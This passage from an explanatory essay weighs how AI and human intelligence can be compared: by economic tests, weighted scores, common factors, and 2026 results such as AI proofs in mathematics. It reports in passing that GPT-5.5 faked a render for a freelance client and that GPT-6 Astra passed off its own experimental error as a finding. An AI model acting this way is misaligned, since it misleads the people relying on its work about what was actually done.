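Economic growth is just as hard to interpret, because building a data center adds to it whether or not the models it runs turn out to be useful.

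Evidence on how AI affects employment is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to hire. It also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Neither finding shows how capable the AI is, since the companies that adopt it most may already have been growing.

Even what people earn is an unreliable measure of AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours of work, though you might expect clients to pay freelancers less as AI improves.

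### Whether people or machines set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed at which AI affects society will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capability. They expect the largest effects to take decades. They also think benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is. The bar exam, for example, tests legal knowledge more than the practical skills a lawyer needs.

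Slow change has good precedents. Businesses could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but American factories saw little benefit from them until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods to suit the motors. Some evidence about AI fits this pattern. OpenAI reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user, and says power users produce more valuable work with it. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it sells computing power, but many people plausibly get much less from AI than they could.

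Limited capability would also explain a slow economic effect. If the best system fails on 84% of freelance projects, a business may have good reason not to give it work. New firms could avoid the delay. A factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild, but someone who starts a company run by AI has no old habits to change, so Patel expects such firms to outcompete established ones. In one early attempt, an AI system running a shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months, according to Huxiu. One shop is very little evidence about what better systems will do.

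Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we should focus on power instead of intelligence. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment, which is looser than the formal measures but similar to them. They point out that people today are biologically almost the same as people thousands of years ago, yet can alter the planet's climate. The difference comes from knowledge and tools, and AI is one more tool that can make people powerful.

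Narayanan and Kapoor split the usual worry about superintelligence into two steps. First, greater capability gives AI systems more power. Second, people lose control of those systems. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly work on the second step, trying to ensure that even a very powerful system would act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather intervene at the first step, by limiting what capable systems can reach and do without approval.

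Economic value makes that first step harder to block. A system that can only suggest purchases is safer than one with a company credit card, but the second saves its owner more time. Businesses will often have a reason to give AI systems more power than is prudent, and those that don't may fall behind their competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that businesses also lose money when such systems make mistakes, as the owners of the San Francisco shop did. That reply is strongest when the business itself bears the losses.

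### The case for economic measures

People who disagree about what intelligence is may still agree that a floor plan is good enough to build from. Economic measures also offer a way to decide how much weight to give each task, a problem Legg and Hutter never solved. If clients pay ten times as much for one project as for another, a tester can give it ten times the weight without inventing a number. But prices reflect what people can afford as well as what they need, so a logo for a wealthy client may get more weight than medicine that a poor patient needs.

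Tests of paid work are useful partly because they can show what AI is able to do before most businesses have tried it. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption and economic growth lagging indicators, since a new technology can take decades to spread.

Economic measures should also be harder to game. Hong and colleagues note that ordinary benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for a particular benchmark. A client checks whatever matters to her and stops paying if the work is useless.

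But this protection depends on the client being able to tell good work from bad. In one freelance project, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and faked an attractive picture with an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see that the two didn't match. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had accepted only 6.3%. Many clients have similar trouble judging the legal advice or tax returns they buy, because they are paying for skills they don't have.

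## Whether people and AI systems can be ranked on one scale

A language model may know far more than a person and reason about as well, but remember nothing of yesterday's conversation. To say which is more intelligent, we have to decide how much each ability counts.

People who expect AI to catch up with humans and then overtake them usually assume that both belong on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model of intelligence and reject it. The assumption is easy to miss in, for example, a forecast that intelligence will grow exponentially, which makes sense only if intelligence is a single quantity.

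They call an intelligence *familiar* if it works much as ours does and *strange* if it doesn't. A dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways no person does.

Even within one task, an AI system can fail on cases that people find easy. Researchers can alter a photo so slightly that no person notices, yet a normally reliable image-recognition program will mislabel it. Some critics conclude that the program never understood what it was looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues which suggest that such programs respond consistently to patterns that people can't see.

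A single absurd mistake or a single high IQ score is weak evidence about a system's general intelligence. A consistent pattern of failure is stronger evidence. For example, a system that fails every task that depends on remembering the previous week has a real gap in its abilities, even if its mind is very different from a person's.

### The argument against a single score

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue roughly as follows:

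1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and an agent can do well in some and badly in others.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to list them all and decide how much each one counts.
4. So any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary. Another formula, about as plausible, would give a very different result.

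The first premise is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but the argument doesn't depend much on that definition. Chollet's measure has the same problem because it averages over different things to learn.

The second premise is plainly true, though some of the examples are weak. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that people would achieve very little in the deep sea or at the center of a star, but that is because our bodies would fail there, not our minds. A better example is that people can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

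The third premise matters most and is hard to refute. Legg and Hutter tried to base the weights on simplicity, but their scores depend on the choice of reference machine. Weights can be reasonable for a particular purpose. A hospital can decide how much a surgeon's memory matters compared with her judgment, but its score would then measure suitability for surgery rather than intelligence.

The conclusion follows, but it matters less in some cases than others. If every plausible set of weights ranks a person above a chess program, that ranking holds even though each set is arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

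### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a person and an AI system take three tests, each with a maximum score of 100:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Learning | Average with equal weights | Average if learning counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 62.5 |
| AI system | 95 | 80 | 15 | 63.3 | 51.3 |

With equal weights, the AI system wins narrowly. If learning counts double, the person wins by about 11 points. They tie when learning counts about 1.18 times as much as each of the other abilities, so a small disagreement about how much learning matters can change the winner.

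The way we combine the scores also matters. In an average, the AI system's knowledge can make up for its poor learning. Someone who thinks a serious weakness should hold back the whole score could instead multiply the three numbers and take the cube root. The person would then score 59.4 and the AI system 48.5, although each ability still counts equally.

The difficulty of the tests can also change the ranking. If the knowledge questions were easier, the person might score 80 on them and the AI system 98. With equal weights, their overall averages would then be 70 and 64.3, so the person would rank higher even though neither had changed. Equal weights therefore don't avoid the problem, because the choice of questions also affects how much each ability counts.

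### Dominance

One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. If the AI system's learning score rose from 15 to 75, it would dominate the person, because its scores of 95, 80 and 75 would be higher than the person's 50, 60 and 70. It would then rank first whatever weights we gave the three abilities. When neither agent dominates the other, the ranking depends on the weights.

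Dominance becomes rarer as we compare more abilities. Suppose two agents are equally likely to be ahead on each ability, and the abilities are unrelated. One agent will dominate the other a quarter of the time if there are three abilities, but only about 0.2% of the time if there are ten. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so dominance is more common than this. But a single exception rules it out, so even a great mathematician doesn't dominate a pocket calculator, which is faster at long division.

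A comparison is still informative when one side falls just short of leading on every ability. If the AI system scored 60 on learning, the person would lead on that ability, but she would rank higher overall only if learning counted more than 6.5 times as much as each of the others. Few people would choose such an extreme weight, so this ranking is much more secure than the one that changed at a weight of 1.18. Testers who publish a combined score could also publish the weight at which the order changes.

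### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues add up a system's scores for ten abilities to get a single AGI score. They took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying how scores on different mental tests correlate. A system that scores the full 100 points matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
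|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| General knowledge, new reasoning, and long-term memory storage and retrieval | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so no choice of weights could rank GPT-4 above GPT-5 on this test.

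How close GPT-5 comes to a person depends much more on the weight given to each ability. It earned 90% of the points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 35% of the points for the other six abilities. Someone who thinks of intelligence as academic ability could use the same results to call GPT-5 almost human-level.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten scores equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total could be misleading, because a system could score 90 with no points for storing long-term memories and would then have a kind of amnesia. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but adding up the scores lets strong abilities make up for a missing one. They recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

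The scale also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already gets full marks for mathematics, so a model that solved famous open problems couldn't score any higher. The AGI score can show how much of the human range of abilities a system has, but not how far it surpasses people in any of them.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The definition describes tasks rather than relying on a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but graders may disagree.

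### A common factor across AI models

The *g* factor partly supports using a single score for people, and AI models' test results correlate even more strongly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, while *g* usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's.

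The choice of tests may explain part of this difference. All 12 used text, and some were so similar that their scores correlated at 0.99. None measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Models can also answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so their scores contain less random error than people's.

It is also unclear what the factor represents. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Scores on different tests could therefore rise together without reflecting one ability. In a school with children of many ages, for example, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. The link would mostly disappear in a class of seven-year-olds.

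Kearns (2026) adjusted for model size in a similar way in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Across 19 tasks, mostly tests of language and reasoning, this lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the common factor, but among models of similar size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others.

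Companies rarely publish the size of their latest models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. In scores from July 2026 for 96 versions of leading models, the release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for the date seemed to weaken the factor, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they leave open whether it measures intelligence or achievement. A model with more training on academic text could do better on all 12 tests without getting better at solving unfamiliar problems. Schooling raises people's test scores too, but nobody has read nearly as much text as a language model trains on.

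The factor may also have weakened as developers began to specialize. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured it on five benchmarks. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from roughly the next six months. Each group had only seven models, so a few unusual ones could have caused the drop.

Krakauer also removed the common factor from the scores of 19 models. Models that then did relatively well on school arithmetic tended to do worse on hard science questions, which he reads as a trade-off between abilities. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when a factor weights five tests about equally, as this one did, a model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model above zero on one test therefore has to be below zero on another. Even without any trade-off, the average correlation between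 tests would be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

A single score still works fairly well for comparing AI models with each other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on one capability scale and finds that it predicts most benchmark scores well, though it notes that one number can't fully describe a model. It mentions an analysis that found a second pattern, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with poor vision and mathematics and was common in Anthropic's Claude models. Zhu used models' other results to predict their scores on benchmarks of paid or practical work. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%.

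But a scale that works for AI models may not work for people. Suppose three models have these scores for knowledge, reasoning and learning:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 60 | 5 |
| Model B | 85 | 70 | 10 |
| Model C | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Person | 50 | 60 | 70 |

The models' scores rise together perfectly, so one number is enough to rank them. But we can't use it to rank the person, who knows less than Model A but learns far better than Model C. A common factor describes how members of one group differ from each other, so it can't show how they compare with someone from another group who has a different mix of abilities.

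### The case for general intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is a single real thing, even in people. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that humans have a set of more specific abilities. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the concept of general intelligence in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A falcon can dive through the air and a whale through the sea, but neither could survive in the other's habitat. Humans didn't evolve to do either, yet we have built machines that fly faster than the falcon and go deeper than the whale. Knowledge accumulated over generations largely made this possible, but developing and using that knowledge still took versatile minds.

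Some programs are also clearly more general than others, even when none of them can do an everyday task such as buying milk. Deep Blue could play only chess. A later version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, also set new records in chess, and a related method learned to play Atari video games.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine two women who move to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, so Beth isn't better on every trip. But Beth will do better on nearly any new trip, and her knowledge would help her avoid traffic or design the streets of another town. We can reasonably call Beth's knowledge more general without deciding how much weight to give each trip.

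Generality can be real even though nobody has a formal measure of it. Doctors can't reduce health to one exact number either, but an Olympic rower is obviously healthier than a patient in intensive care.

In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the term "human-level" because it can mean several things. They call an AI system smarter than humans if it is clearly better than the most competent individuals across a wide range of difficult tasks, even if those people stay ahead on a few. They compare this with chess, where no one can name the day programs reached human level, but programs had certainly passed it by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

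This definition doesn't fully avoid the problem of weights, since someone has to choose the tasks and decide how many exceptions to allow. But if a system were far ahead on nearly every task, most reasonable choices would lead to the same answer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI will probably keep some weaknesses compared with people because it works so differently from a brain. That is a good reason to expect unusual mistakes, but not to expect any particular weakness to last. For example, reasoning about new problems was one of GPT-4's greatest weaknesses, but not one of GPT-5's.

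### Which people and which AI systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a Google DeepMind statement that describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". "Humans" here could mean average adults, experts or everyone working together. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one well-educated adult and explicitly exclude the combined abilities of all such adults. Yudkowsky and Soares use the most competent individuals as their standard, while Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts.

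Suppose a lawyer, a doctor and a mathematician take tests in all three of their subjects. Each scores 90 in her own subject and 40 in the other two, while an AI system scores 80 in all three. The AI system averages 80, and each person averages about 57. But in every subject, the AI system scores lower than the best person. Both comparisons are fair, but the second is with a team of three, because no one person scored 90 in everything.

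We also have to decide which tools each side can use. Krakauer compares testing a model without its usual tools to forbidding a literate person to write anything down. He argues that intelligence belongs to the person or model together with their tools. A model's harness can greatly change its score, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show.

People should have their usual tools too, but for many people these now include AI. A person who can consult the AI system could at least match its score by copying its answers, and would do worse only if she overruled correct ones. The test would then measure how well the two work together. To find out whether the AI system is more capable than the person, testers would have to let her use books and a calculator but not AI.

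### The agents that solved Navier–Stokes

Many copies of one model can do far more than a single copy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that, under the equations that describe how fluids move, a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down within a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this could happen.

About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents used an unreleased OpenAI model and that the company's mathematicians directed them. Willison quotes OpenAI's figures, which include 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. GPT-6 Astra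 then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

To compare this with human work, we could count hours, money or words. These rough calculations give very different answers:

| What we count | The agents' total | Equivalent for one mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $6.5 million | 43 years at $150,000 a year |
| Working time | Up to 880,000 hours | 440 years at 2,000 hours a year |
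| Words written | About 100 billion | 20,000 years at 40 words a minute |

Willison estimated the cost using GPT-6 Astra's public prices, since OpenAI hasn't published a price for the model it used. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports only that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". None of these figures includes the cost of training the model.

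The result is strong evidence of what such a group can do in mathematics, but we can't infer from it how capable one agent is. If 10,000 agents worked separately and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. So a group can be likely to succeed even when each member would almost certainly fail alone. The calculation doesn't describe these agents exactly, because they shared their work.

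A fairer human comparison would be a large research team, or everyone who had worked on the problem. The agents could also draw on decades of published mathematics, and Axios reports that OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumors that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Such a rumor can help by suggesting that these problems are within reach. Credit for the result is in dispute.

### Whether human intelligence is collective

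A February 2026 article from The Conversation argues that comparing AI with human intelligence as if they competed on the same terms is a category error. Human intelligence is social and depends on having a body, and even the most original scientist relies on shared language, methods and institutions. According to the article, AI systems work in isolation and don't cooperate.

The Navier–Stokes agents are a counterexample to the last claim, since they exchanged an average of about 270 messages each. The rest of the argument is more convincing. People's achievements do depend on what they learn from others, but so do language models' achievements.

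Models don't learn from all of human culture. According to The Conversation, about 80% of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak. A small community may therefore have knowledge that no model has, much as the Yandruwandha knew how to prepare nardoo when the explorers Burke and Wills did not.

These are good reasons to be careful about what we compare, but they don't make comparison a mistake. Students learn almost everything they know from other people, but an exam can still show which of them is better at algebra. In the same way, we can compare one person with one AI system, or a research team with a group of agents, as long as we state the conditions.

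Comparing AI with all of humanity is harder than comparing it with one person. If humanity's abilities include those of the tools it has built, AI can never exceed them, so the comparison has to be with humanity without AI. Testers can take AI away from one person for an afternoon, but they can't take it away from everyone to see how much science would slow down.

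## Whether AI already exceeds people, measure by measure

Four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and computer science think that AI already has general intelligence at the human level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made their case in the journal *Nature* in February. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, explains that they look for both breadth and depth. A system with breadth has abilities in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and one with depth does well in each of them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

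1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do.
2. It doesn't have to be perfect or master every subject, since no person does, and its mind doesn't have to work like ours.
3. We conclude that other people are generally intelligent from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should judge machines in the same way.
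5. By that standard, the leading language models are generally intelligent.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the real people. At the expert level, a system wins gold medals at olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever do. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had already reached the expert level.

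This argument is about whether AI meets a standard, which it could do without exceeding people, just as a student can pass an exam without outscoring the rest of the class.

### Objections to Chen and colleagues

Since February, AI has proved theorems that nobody had proved before. This greatly weakens some critics' objection that language models only recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail on new problems.

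Others say that a model that makes things up can't be intelligent. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. A commenter on Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor can at least tell you which subjects she knows poorly, while a model's errors are unpredictable. This is a good point, and testers can check it. On the factual tests from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5 usually guessed when it didn't know the answer. On a later version of the tests, Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only about one in eight of the questions it didn't get right. Models can evidently get better at recognizing what they don't know.

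Critics also point out that children learn from far fewer examples than models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach her level plays as well as one who reached it in one. That is true, but it answers the critics only if intelligence means skill, which Chollet denies.

The objection about bodies exposes a problem with their definition. They say that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him any less intelligent. Another commenter, Daniel Story, replied that such an alien might well be intelligent but wouldn't fit their definition if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks people can do. They could answer that "almost all" leaves room for a few exceptions, but the definition gives no way to decide which exceptions to allow. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the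 related criticism that they slip from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI.

Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require an agent to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. He is right that the comparison doesn't rule this out. But an employee who works only on what her manager assigns can still be brilliant, so a lack of independent goals is weak evidence against intelligence.

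The argument is fairly convincing about breadth, but less so about "almost all" cognitive tasks, because olympiads and doctoral-level questions cover only some of the things people do with their minds. These questions state the problem, so they don't test the ability to work out what the problem is, which takes up much of a working day.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

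The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system uses a computer. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether 72.6% supports or undermines the claim.

The society also notes that a different, more capable OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to check it. People can easily credit "AI" with the best result of every system, though nobody would credit one person with both Kasparov's chess and Hawking's physics.

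Both men have a financial interest in the answer, since Huang sells the chips that AI runs on and Brockman sells the model. Aguilera Briones argues that profiting from a definition doesn't make it false, but that we should treat it as we would a safety standard written by the company it regulates. Neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition that could be examined in this way.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's November model, is more careful to define AGI, so readers can understand its verdict even if they disagree with it. It defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts on most of the intellectual work people can do at a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. The reviewer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. With no public instructions to follow,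 the model studied the code of the apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games at the first attempt. The reviewer still called the model only "almost" AGI, because it fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

### Two famous problems in mathematics

If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, the best evidence that AI exceeds people comes from mathematics.

One of the problems is how fast anyone can multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers. For large grids with *n* rows and *n* columns, the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to 2.371. It can't go below 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers,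 but many researchers hoped it could reach 2.

According to OpenAI, one of its unreleased models proved that it can't, and that the exponent is exactly 9/4. iXBT reports that the computer-checked version of the proof covers methods that don't use division. The table shows how much each exponent matters:

| Exponent | What doubling the grids does to the work |
|---|---|
| 3 (textbook method) | Multiplies it by 8 |
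| 2.81 (Strassen, 1969) | Multiplies it by 7 |
| 2.371 (best known in 2024) | Multiplies it by 5.2 |
| 2.25 (the limit in OpenAI's proof) | Multiplies it by 4.8 |
| 2 (what many had hoped for) | Multiplies it by 4 |

Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the result came in two parts. In October, OpenAI published methods that get arbitrarily close to 9/4. In November, it published a proof that no method can do better. This is a very different kind of task because the proof has to cover methods nobody has thought of yet.

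The model did this by relating matrix multiplication to a simpler problem, checking whether a list contains the same item twice. It showed that a faster way to multiply matrices would make it possible to compress many of the circuits that check separate lists into one circuit smaller than is mathematically possible. The faster method therefore can't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof that the exponent is above 2 at all than by the number 2.25.

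The other problem is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which seem to be scattered at random. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within about a day, using several independent checking programs. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times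 (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026) that he had never expected even a weaker version to be proved in his lifetime. OpenAI had proved that weaker version in October.

It is hard to think of a tougher comparison than the best mathematicians of the past 167 years, many of whom had tried to solve the problem.

According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. This complicates the comparison, because strictly a person and an AI system did together what no one had managed before. But Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, so it would be odd to treat Claude as merely his tool.

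A person may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shared his work with colleagues months earlier. If the proof is correct, the problem was within human ability. That would weaken this one example, but Hindustan Times counts hundreds of other long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September.

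The larger doubt is whether ability in mathematics extends to other kinds of tasks. Understanding AI suggests that models might still struggle to plan a wedding even if they could solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do its staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger trial that followed in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

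The graders used a list of what they would expect from a human employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of these expectations on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the unmet expectations may be the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, instead of noticing the mistake and starting again, as a careful researcher would have.

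Newer models still fell short in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Part of this result comes from how Epoch chose the tasks. In October it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If a test excludes whatever AI can already do, AI will fail everything that is left. The list is also short, and whether a chart suits Epoch's style is partly a matter of taste.

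The result also depends on which people AI is compared with. Epoch compared the models with its own staff, whom it hired for their skill at this work. Most adults would fail these tasks too, probably by more than Fable 5.2 did. The trial is good evidence that AI hasn't overtaken skilled professionals at their own jobs, but it doesn't show that AI is less capable than a typical person. The Center for AI Safety also compared AI with professionals, and found in July that Claude Fable 5 matched freelancers on only 15.8% of projects.

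The results from mathematics and from Epoch are more consistent than they seem. In Epoch's results, models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, and worst when they had to use judgment or work out a pattern from examples. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is extremely difficult, but the task is clearly defined because mathematicians know exactly what would count as a proof, and a computer can check one. Choosing a research question depends more on judgment, since nobody can write down exactly what makes one worth asking.

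Noam Brown of OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agrees that it can solve extremely hard problems, but found that it struggles to work out what the user wanted. They can both be right, because Brown's claim covers only some domains. But even a pocket calculator surpasses people at arithmetic, so his claim is useful only if we know which domains he means.

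### Learning, knowledge and power

Measured by how efficiently it learns, AI now exceeds ordinary people at new games. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. But that result doesn't show that Astra can retain what it learns from one month to the next, as a new employee does.

If intelligence is measured by breadth of knowledge, AI passed every individual person some time ago. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam makes the lead clearer. A group of specialists with time to answer would be a much closer match, and a person who says "I don't know" may still be a safer source than a model that guesses.

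If intelligence is power, AI does not exceed even a small-town mayor. A model has no legal authority or property of its own, and its developer can switch it off. By this measure, a system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would still be less intelligent than the mayor, which is a good reason to reject the measure.

### Whether understanding is a further measure

On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published a joint letter. Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* prints the full text. The medalists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is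 threat to field* (2026), they say that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding and insight.

Their reason is that people who solved famous problems in the past had usually found new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied and taught. A gym might similarly judge its members' fitness by how fast they can cover a mile, but this measure would fail if someone rode a motorcycle.

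The medalists' letter is about what mathematics is for, so it doesn't move the standard for intelligence. It would be just as true if AI were far more intelligent than they are. The idea also predates the proof. In 1994 William Thurston, another Fields medalist, wrote that mathematicians' real work is helping people understand mathematics. In March 2026, eight months before the proof, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

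Someone who used the letter to argue that AI isn't intelligent would have a weaker case. If a person proved the Riemann hypothesis, nobody would ask for further evidence that she understood mathematics. We could reasonably ask for more from a machine, since we can infer less about its other abilities from a high score on one task than we could about a person's, but then we should say what it has to do.

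Some parts of understanding are fairly easy to test. A mathematician who understands a proof can explain it to a student, adapt its main idea to another problem and say which steps matter most. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found what looks like a second major result in the matrix multiplication paper's proof. If specialists confirm it, the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for repeats must grow faster than the list does. Researchers had been trying to prove something like this since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced the result, and Zamir couldn't tell whether anyone at the company had noticed it.

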